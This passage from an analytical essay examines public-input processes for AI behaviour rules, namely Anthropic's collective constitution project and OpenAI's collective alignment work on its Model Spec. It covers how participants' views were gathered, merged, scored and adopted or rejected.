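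Participants in this project still had more influence over the agenda than raters usually do. They could raise a subject the organisers had not thought of. Anyone can also read the finished clauses and compare them with the model's behaviour. Coyne adds that a language model applying such a constitution, instead of a company's own list, extends the judgement of a representative body rather than that of the company. But the participants could not make Anthropic adopt the result. The project trained a research model on all 75 clauses. For Claude 3, released in 2024, Anthropic took one principle from the project, on respect for the rights of disabled people.

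### Public input on OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's public-input work combines ratings with changes to its written rules, the Model Spec. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had been running pilot studies with around 1,000 people, and in August it published the results of an exercise called collective alignment. According to OpenAI, the roughly 1,000 participants lived in 19 countries, about a third in the United States. They had to read English but could explain their choices in their native language. For each of 5 to 20 prompts, participants ranked four answers, but they did not review the text of the Model Spec.

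To compare participants' rankings with the Spec, OpenAI had a language model rank the same answers by applying the Spec's rules. The model agreed with participants about 80% of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had learned from data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. Part of the agreement may therefore come from the model's training rather than from the Spec.

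The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers drafted some proposed changes after reading participants' comments, and a language model drafted others. Staff then weighed the proposals against safety policy, practical constraints and products already in development. OpenAI did not check the final proposals with participants, and says that changes to rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy are less likely to succeed.

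One change clarified the rule on political persuasion. OpenAI now allows political content written for a broad audience on any subject, including a particular politician or party, as long as it doesn't exploit the characteristics of an individual or a demographic group. OpenAI did not adopt two other proposals that had considerable support. One was to let the model write more tailored political content, which OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. Its usage rules also prohibit individualised campaign messages for distribution.

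Many participants also supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI said this fitted its existing intentions but needed more work on safeguards. In October 2025 it announced it would allow such content. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the decision against critics by saying that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*). Many participants had wanted this outcome, but OpenAI decided when it would happen.

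These decisions fit the evidence model, because OpenAI learned what a varied group of people preferred and then weighed that against other considerations. This was defensible for political targeting, since participants judged one answer at a time and could not see what millions of tailored messages might do to an election. A citizens' assembly with more time and information might have reached the same conclusion, but nobody can know because OpenAI didn't take the question back to the participants.

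In January 2026, Hitzig and colleagues at OpenAI published more of the participants' responses. Besides ranking answers, participants had rated six prepared criteria for each prompt from −10 to 10 and could write their own. Language models filtered out unclear, contradictory and irrelevant entries, leaving about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. A shorter version merges similar criteria and keeps up to four compatible ones per prompt, chosen by average rating.

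Merging criteria can change what people asked for. One criterion for the basic-income question was that the model should take the possible loss of work incentives seriously. Another was a suggestion to keep the payment low enough that people still have a reason to work. The short version appears to combine these into an instruction to discuss work incentives, including how a low payment can preserve them. Someone who wanted the model to take the objection seriously now gets the objection along with a reply to it.

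The scoring rule for the full version also involves a judgement about how much influence each person should have. It multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If 16 people give a criterion an average of 4, it contributes 4 × 2 = 8 points. Only the person who wrote a new criterion rated it, so someone who rates their own criterion 10 contributes 10 points, more than the 16 people combined. OpenAI used these scores to compare models, and Hitzig and colleagues invite others to try different rules.

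OpenAI has been fairly open about the limits of this work, which counts against a charge of responsibility laundering. It disclosed proposals it had turned down, labelled the criteria as participants' views and not its own, and listed legitimacy among its unresolved concerns. But the company still decides how its models should behave. OpenAI explained in March 2026 that anyone at the company can propose an edit to the Spec, and that a group of staff from different departments approves the final version.
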